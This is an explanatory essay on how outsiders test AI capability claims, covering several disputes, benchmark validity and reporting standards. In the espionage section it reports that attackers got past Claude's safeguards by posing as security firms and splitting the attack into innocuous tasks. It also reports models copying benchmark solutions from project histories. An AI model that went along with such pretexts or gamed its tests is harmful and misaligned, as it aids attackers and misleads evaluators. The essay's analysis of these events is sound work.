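Within days Alex Lawsen, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that named the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen mainly objected to the Tower of Hanoi test, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple's researchers had asked the models to write out every move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several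 models managed it. Lawsen also found that Apple's researchers had counted the models as failing some larger River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of characters must cross in a small boat, that have no solution.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Its point about output limits explains only part of the result. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move. That is well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and R1, yet accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks. A small, steady error rate would be enough to cause this. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, solves seven disks (127 moves) in 28% of attempts and ten disks in about 0.003%. The apparent sudden loss of reasoning may just be occasional errors adding up over a long task, although that would not explain why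 the models' reasoning also got shorter.

In early July, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues published *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, which retested models on both disputed puzzles. They asked for the Hanoi solution in stages, so that output length no longer mattered, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. For River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Apple's researchers had been partly right about Hanoi and wrong about River Crossing. Finding this out took less than four weeks and didn't require Apple's permission.

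The claim has since narrowed further. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle into single moves and had copies of a language model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. So the earlier 2025 result holds for one model of that time writing a long answer unaided, and it was never good evidence about what a system built from such models could do. No important public decision seems to have depended on it, and the confusion probably did little harm beyond a month of bad headlines.

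### An espionage campaign that AI largely ran

A past event is harder to rerun than a puzzle. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

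People overstated the claim as they repeated it. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by saying that Anthropic claimed at least thirty breaches, when Anthropic had claimed thirty targets. Anthropic's public summary also wrongly gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

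Security researchers mostly complained about what Anthropic's report left out. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from. Another organisation that finds the same traces can infer that the same campaign has hit it too, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Anthropic published no indicators. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing readers could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. A consultant rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in a comment quoted by The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

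Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Some outsiders could therefore check parts of the story, but none of them seems to have published a confirmation or a denial, so everyone else knows no more than before. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but listed what defenders still did not know, including how often people had to intervene and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

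The 80 to 90% figure shows why those details matter. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person works for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person works for five to twenty minutes. People account for about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples, less than the 10 to 20% of total effort Anthropic assigns them. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic did not explain whether its estimate includes that labour. If it doesn't, the AI's share of the whole operation was smaller than the reported 80 to 90%.

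More evidence came out in Congress. Thirteen days after the report, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). At the hearing on 17 December, which the committee later transcribed in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave three grounds for blaming China: the network the attackers used to hide, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Those hours would fit a private contractor in China as well as a state agency, so the case for blaming the state probably depends mostly on the network evidence, which the public cannot see. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco,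 had told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to choose a closely watched American model when they could have used a Chinese one.

Graham also told the committee that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, that Claude often invented results, and that the attack still needed a human operator at several points. These admissions make the account more believable because they weaken the company's own story. However, at the same hearing, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen described attacks with "little to no human interaction". Members cited the campaign or the wider threat to argue for renewing a law on sharing cyber threat information and to attack chip sales to China. Graham asked for government testing of models and better channels for sharing intelligence. Several of these policies may be sensible whatever happened in September 2025, but Congress was discussing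 them within five weeks, based on a report that the public could not check.

The general claim has since become more plausible, but the particular one remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the operating model that Anthropic had described in 2025. The report gave more detail this time, including aliases and malware names, and noted that Microsoft had published its own account of a method one group used, so outsiders can compare the two accounts. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, all involving misuse of its own models, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

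### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

Anthropic's next large claim about hacking reached an outside tester much sooner. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic would give eleven partner organisations and more than forty others access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair important software first.

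Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the company's evidence. Software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding them made some claims hard to verify, and published digital fingerprints of the withheld documents so that readers could later confirm that they had existed in April. They also had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If the same held for the rest, there would be thousands of serious flaws. But the 198 may not resemble the others, because Anthropic sent the reports that looked most severe to human reviewers first.

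Sceptics soon had evidence too. The security company AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap, public models, which recognised many of them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said this made it unclear how much of an advance the new models were. The Decoder went further with its headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued for discounting a company's claims until somebody independent has verified them.

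AISLE's result was relevant but narrow. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them, and AISLE had tested only the easiest part of finding them, which is recognising a flaw in a short piece of code. Finding one among millions of lines is much harder, and exploiting it is a separate skill. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in the design of a padlock, and exploiting it to making the lockpick.

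The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test more. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of cyber test on other models since 2023. AISI's results were public by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, says the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model in a simulated company network where a complete takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

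AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but the testers could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The tests also used puzzles and a practice network of known design, so they hardly tested Anthropic's claim about finding thousands of unknown flaws in real software, although Willison read the results as support for it.

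A month later the institute tested a newer version. It finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could be luck, but success on the second network was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the two versions had shared a name, and that the earlier one really was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. This cleared up part of the argument, because some of the people who disagreed about "Mythos Preview" had been describing different models.

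Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, and found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, but the newer and harder tests show a wide gap between the two models. Anthropic's claim therefore held up on exploitation.

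The claim about finding flaws is still less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, but those organisations and their suppliers had just received a great deal of money and computing to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did much better than the AI tools the maintainers already used. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage here may be that it saves human reviewers time by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious.

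Checking the individual flaws has gone slowly. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had counted more than ten thousand serious ones, and the company wrote that verifying, reporting and repairing them now took longer than finding them. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. Software makers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Slow repairs don't show that the findings were wrong, but the original claim of "thousands" will be hard to settle while so few have been through the whole process.

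Anthropic had already made the main decision on its own by choosing which organisations could use the model first to defend themselves. Schneier on Security objected that the public would suffer the consequences of anything the company overlooked. The institute's test came too late to influence Anthropic's choice, but it did give other organisations a government-backed reason to attend to basic security.

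### What the four disputes have in common

| Claim | What outsiders had | First informative check | Result so far | Decided meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 matches o1 and cost under $6 million | Weights, model size, chip-hours | 9 days, for quality | Close to o1; final run plausible, total spending unknown | Share sales, app bans |
| Reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles | Puzzles, prompts, public models | Days for objections, under 4 weeks for a rerun | Upheld in part for one puzzle, wrong for another | Little |
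| AI did 80–90% of an espionage campaign | A narrative; indicators for partners only | None in public | Plausible, unconfirmed | Congressional hearing |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | A few repaired flaws; access for AISI | 7 days | Exploiting upheld, finding unclear | Limited release |

Disputes progressed fastest where outsiders could run the model or the test. Released weights let outsiders check R1 in days, and Apple's published puzzles let critics find mistakes that its own researchers had missed. Outsiders could do neither with Mythos Preview, but a government evaluator with access and a record of comparable tests checked it nearly as quickly. The seven days slightly understate the time this took, because the institute had the model before the public had heard of it. In the espionage case, the people with access to the evidence did not publish, and the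 public dispute has made little progress.

Each condition helped settle only the part of a claim it applied to. Outsiders could learn nothing about DeepSeek's budget from R1's weights, and little about flaws in real software from AISI's practice networks. In every case somebody also had to work out what the claim was, because the news version was broader than what the claimant had written.

Four hand-picked cases cannot prove the pattern. All of them became famous, partly because people argued about them, so claims that outsiders quietly confirmed or ignored are missing. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to access. One concerns a past espionage campaign, and releasing Claude's weights would not have shown who typed the instructions. A fair test would need a large set of claims, chosen before anyone knew how the disputes would end, with the date of the first outside check for each.

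## Stating a claim so that it can be tested

People who make capability claims can prevent much of the confusion in disputes like these by wording each claim so that a specific result would refute it. When they don't, readers can partly make up for this by comparing the claim with the test behind it.

### The three-step check

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief for policymakers, reduces this comparison to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

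The reader decides whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. A construct is abstract, such as intelligence or reasoning, and testers have to infer it from things they can measure. High accuracy at arithmetic is strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but very weak evidence that it is intelligent.

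*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, explains that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. If a system can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to expect that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs much more evidence, because an expert also needs common sense, adaptability and an awareness of their own thinking.

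To judge whether test and claim match, the brief asks about five kinds of validity:

- *Content validity*: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- *Criterion validity*: do its results agree with an established standard?
- *Construct validity*: does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- *External validity*: do the results hold in other settings?
- *Consequential validity*: did its designers consider what happens when people act on the scores?

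The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly, and some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports a much narrower claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It supports this claim because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests.

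The claim that a model can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and doesn't test whether a model can answer without being given options. The claim that a model has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. To support it, researchers would have to show that GPQA's questions cover many types of reasoning, that scores agree with other reasoning tests and real graduate examinations, and that the skill extends to logic puzzles or philosophy. The brief describes its scoring as subjective, but a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

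Scores on GPQA have risen a great deal since it appeared. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a top score of 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that it can no longer separate the leading models. A score of 96% is strong evidence that a model can answer these multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show how well the model reasons in general. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the brief gives the experts' score of 65% for all 448 questions, while Artificial Analysis gives the same figure for the hardest 198. Anyone who says that the best model beats PhD holders by 31 points may therefore be comparing results on different questions.

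### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

GPQA is one of the better benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 benchmarks to find out how well benchmarks generally measure what their designers say they measure. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

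Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or had no clear meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About a third (32.4%) included a human baseline. A claim that a model has reached "human level" on one of the other benchmarks would need a human baseline from another source.

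These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should precisely define the ability they want to measure, avoid measuring other abilities along with it, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use proper statistics to compare models, study the errors models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures that ability.

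Scores on a sound test can mislead, as two mathematics tests show. Students take AIME, an American exam, without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. GSM8K, a set of word problems, is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. But its designers say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model could improve its score by getting better at either.

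Words such as "reasoning" may not pick out a separate ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

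A benchmark may measure something other than its stated subject. BBQ is supposed to test for social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. A claim that describes the tasks rather than naming an ability avoids this problem, because the description is true whatever ability the tasks measure.

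### How tests wear out

A benchmark that once supported a claim can stop supporting it. One example is SWE-bench Verified, the programming test on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a description of a fault in a real open-source program and the code from before a human programmer repaired it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove the bad ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

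One reason was that the hidden tests were often wrong. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name is not in the description, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name. Other tests check for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

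These faults limit how high a model can fairly score. They affect 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the whole set. If nobody can pass those fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10%.

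The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case while recalling the release notes of the software it was repairing. These results prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much this raised their scores, and the results don't show it. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but readers can check its examples because the problems are public.

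OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but soon withdrew the recommendation. The best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of them to be broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. A model that solved every sound problem and no others would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. At least 7.7 points of the top score must therefore have come from broken problems, or 14.4 points if the engineers were right.

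Some of the broken problems are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Models can also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. New or secret questions can make copying harder, but they don't fix faulty tests. Anyone who cites a benchmark should therefore say which version was used and when the model was tested, and readers should check for problems found since then.

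### What a claimant should specify

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes a template for any measurement: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. An example would be the share of correct repairs among all faults reported in Python programs. A capability claim needs a few more details, because the result also depends on the set-up and usually implies a comparison. Whoever makes the claim should specify seven things:

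1. *The model version.* People argued past each other about Claude Mythos Preview because two versions had the same name.
2. *The elicitation.* In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on SWE-bench Verified and changed the limits on how much text they could process. Scores rose significantly, although the models were the same.
3. *The range of tasks.* This includes how the testers chose the tasks and which ones they left out. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems, for instance, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers.
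4. *The comparison group.* "Better than doctors" could mean better than specialists with a full set of records or better than students in a hurry.
5. *The success threshold.* The claimant should set it before seeing the results, or any score can become a success.
6. *The reliability.* A model that succeeds once in ten attempts and one that succeeds every time both "can" do the task.
7. *The result that would refute the claim.* If the claimant can't think of one, the claim is not ready to test.

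"This model has PhD-level reasoning" specifies none of these. With invented numbers, a testable version might read as follows:

> The version of Model M released on 1 October 2026 answers newly written, open-ended exam questions in biology, physics and chemistry at least as accurately as people who hold a PhD in the subject and have an hour for each question. It also answers at least 70% of the questions correctly in all of four separate runs. Both standards apply to the model at its highest reasoning setting, without web access or other tools. To test the claim, examiners mark answers to 300 such questions without knowing which are the model's. The claim is false if the model misses either standard by more than sampling error could explain.

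The new version no longer mentions reasoning, because a correct exam answer may come from reasoning or from memory. Anyone who still wants to claim that the model reasons would have to add a test that distinguishes the two, for example by changing details of familiar problems so that the remembered answer is wrong. A model's score of 96% on GPQA would not establish the new claim either, since GPQA is multiple-choice and its questions have been public for years.

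Claims that AI *cannot* do something need the same list. Someone who writes that language models cannot diagnose patients should name the models, the set-up and the kinds of patient. One system that reliably succeeded under those conditions would then refute the claim.

### Best-case and dependable performance

Of the seven items, reliability is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because a single average doesn't show it. The right measure depends on what the user needs. A hospital that acts on every answer needs the model to be right each time, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the best case matters. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which is alarming even though that success rate would be poor for a tool people have to depend on.

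The pass@k rule, under which one success in *k* attempts is enough, measures the best case. The matching measure of dependability is pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all *k* attempts succeed. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, its expected score under this stricter rule is

pass^k = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.9 and four attempts, the model scores 99.99% by the best-case rule and 66% by the strict one.

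*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, used both rules on 18 models. It has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related ones. The questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would succeed in four attempts.

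The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, or sixteen in a row.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen answers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
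| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

One mistake in sixteen fails the whole group, so error rates of 2 to 4% add up, and an average of 85.8% does not mean that these models get 14% of their answers wrong. But the strict measure reveals differences that matter to someone who needs long runs of correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers must be right.

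Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability, since nearly all of them get at least one answer right in every group. This standard is generous, because one correct answer in sixteen, to any of a group's four questions, is enough to meet it. The table suggests otherwise for GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves 97.9% of questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times. When it fails a question, it nearly always fails it again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. Asking the model again or taking a majority vote of its answers would not help with those questions.

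The scores also depend on the set-up. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it had less time to reason. Most of the drop was on mathematical and rule-following tasks, and its results on vision tasks barely changed.

Two features of the benchmark limit what anyone can claim from it. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models are probably more dependable on everyday questions than these scores suggest. People also answered only one of the four related questions in each group, once, so the benchmark doesn't show how often they would get all four right. They got 90.8% of their questions right, which is below the best models' results on a single try. If their errors were independent, they would get all four right only about 68% of the time. The results therefore support the claim that leading models are not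 fully dependable on easy questions, but not the claim that they are less dependable than people.

### Whether precise claims are too narrow for policy

Officials usually need to answer a much broader question than how a model does on 300 exam questions, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. Many narrow, well-supported claims may never add up to an answer, and Salaudeen and colleagues accept that nobody can build a tailored test for every claim. A developer could also take advantage of the demand for precision by publishing only the narrow claims it is sure will pass a test and leaving the important ones unstated.

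They reply that a test too weak to support a broad claim can still support a smaller one. Officials shouldn't discard a mathematics score because it doesn't measure reasoning, and they can still consider the broad claim if they ask for the extra evidence it needs. This seems right to a point. An official who hears that a model has "PhD-level reasoning" has to guess what it could do in a laboratory. An official given the precise claim still has to guess, but can see how far the guess goes beyond what was tested and ask for evidence about the untested part.

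Desai and colleagues' findings give the objection some support. If benchmarks of different abilities rank models in much the same order, one general ability may explain many of the scores, and a narrow test could then indicate how strong a model is more broadly. Desai and colleagues did not isolate such an ability. Even if it exists, a ranking shows only which model is stronger, not whether that model is good enough for a particular job. Broad indexes are therefore more useful to an official who asks whether one country's models are ahead of another's than to one who asks whether a model can run a cyberattack unaided.

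The objection is much weaker if officials start from the decision and work back to the claim. Suppose they want to know whether a model would let amateurs break into hospital networks. They could specify that amateurs using the model will be compared with amateurs using a search engine, that the tasks will involve networks like those of real hospitals, and that one success in several attempts will count. They could also decide in advance what success rate would lead them to restrict the model. The resulting claim would be as precise as one about exam questions, and it would address the decision they have to make.

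Governments can ask developers to do some of this work. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring developers to state which capability claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are good evidence for those claims, before a system is used in a critical field such as healthcare. The European Union's AI Act already lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and so carry heavier obligations. If those benchmarks measure the wrong thing, regulators could impose these obligations on a safe model or fail to impose them on a dangerous one.

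## Reporting the evidence behind a claim

A developer that has worded its claim precisely still has to show readers the evidence. For most leading models, the developer publishes this evidence at release in a model report, also called a system card. The report gives scores on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and states the developer's conclusion about the risk. It often leaves out information an outsider would need to judge the scores or the conclusion.

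### What the STREAM standard requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, though many of its criteria would also suit tests of hacking. It has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for reaching a minimum level and a full point for reaching a fuller one. The table gives one criterion from each category.

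| Category | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability tested, who might misuse it and how | Why the test is a suitable measure of that ability |
| Test construction and grading (9) | How many questions the model answered | How the developer chose them, if it used only part of a longer test |
| Elicitation (3) | A list of prompting methods, tools and sampling strategies | Detailed descriptions, including limits on time and text |
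| Model performance (3) | A confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty | The number of runs behind the score |
| Baseline (5) | The number and qualifications of the people who took the test | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation (5) | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer had registered this in advance |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Some are for human graders and others are for AI graders. A developer that has no human baseline can instead explain why and offer another comparison.

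The elicitation category also covers which version of the model the developer tested and which safeguards were switched on. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model, one of which, Fable, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refused a biology question, its score would reveal little about what Mythos could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the disclosures of eight companies, credits Anthropic with running its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

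The criteria on interpretation go furthest beyond normal practice. Developers have to predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. They also have to disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them. Outsiders couldn't learn either of these by rerunning the test.

All of this must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published a human baseline but the developer leaves it out of the report, the developer gets no credit for it. A developer may withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Even then, the score measures only disclosure. A developer could get full marks for a bad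 test by describing it completely, but readers could then see that the test was bad.

### How three company reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company met the minimum, and for eight of these at least one earned full credit. But the companies disclosed much less about any single test. Anthropic met the minimum on at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and Google on at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

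The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But OpenAI's readers had no warning that the easier version might not show a difference between the two models, and they could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

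Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM. To limit their bias, two of them usually scored each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. The reports they scored came out before STREAM did. They picked three companies that already disclosed more than most, so the rest of the industry was probably worse.

### A general format for evaluation records

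Applying STREAM requires people to read each report closely, which is impractical for thousands of models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more general format that software fills in from public databases. The format links each score to the exact subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500.

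Each card has four signals, which show whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score is comparable with others. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while officials see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures describe only the databases, so they may overstate the problem if developers published some settings elsewhere.

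Evaluation Cards cover far more tests than STREAM but call for less information about each one. They help a reader compare models, but they don't require a developer to explain what a score implies about risk, which an official deciding whether to restrict a model would want to know. They also flag a disagreement whenever two parties' scores differ by more than 5%, without allowing for sampling error. On a small test, chance alone can easily cause a larger difference.

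### How far chance can move a score

If a language model controlling a simulated robot succeeds in 61 of 100 episodes spread over ten tasks, a good report should include an estimate of how much the score might have differed with other episodes.

The simplest calculation treats every episode as independent. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is then

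√(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 10 points, so the model's true success rate is probably between 51% and 71%.

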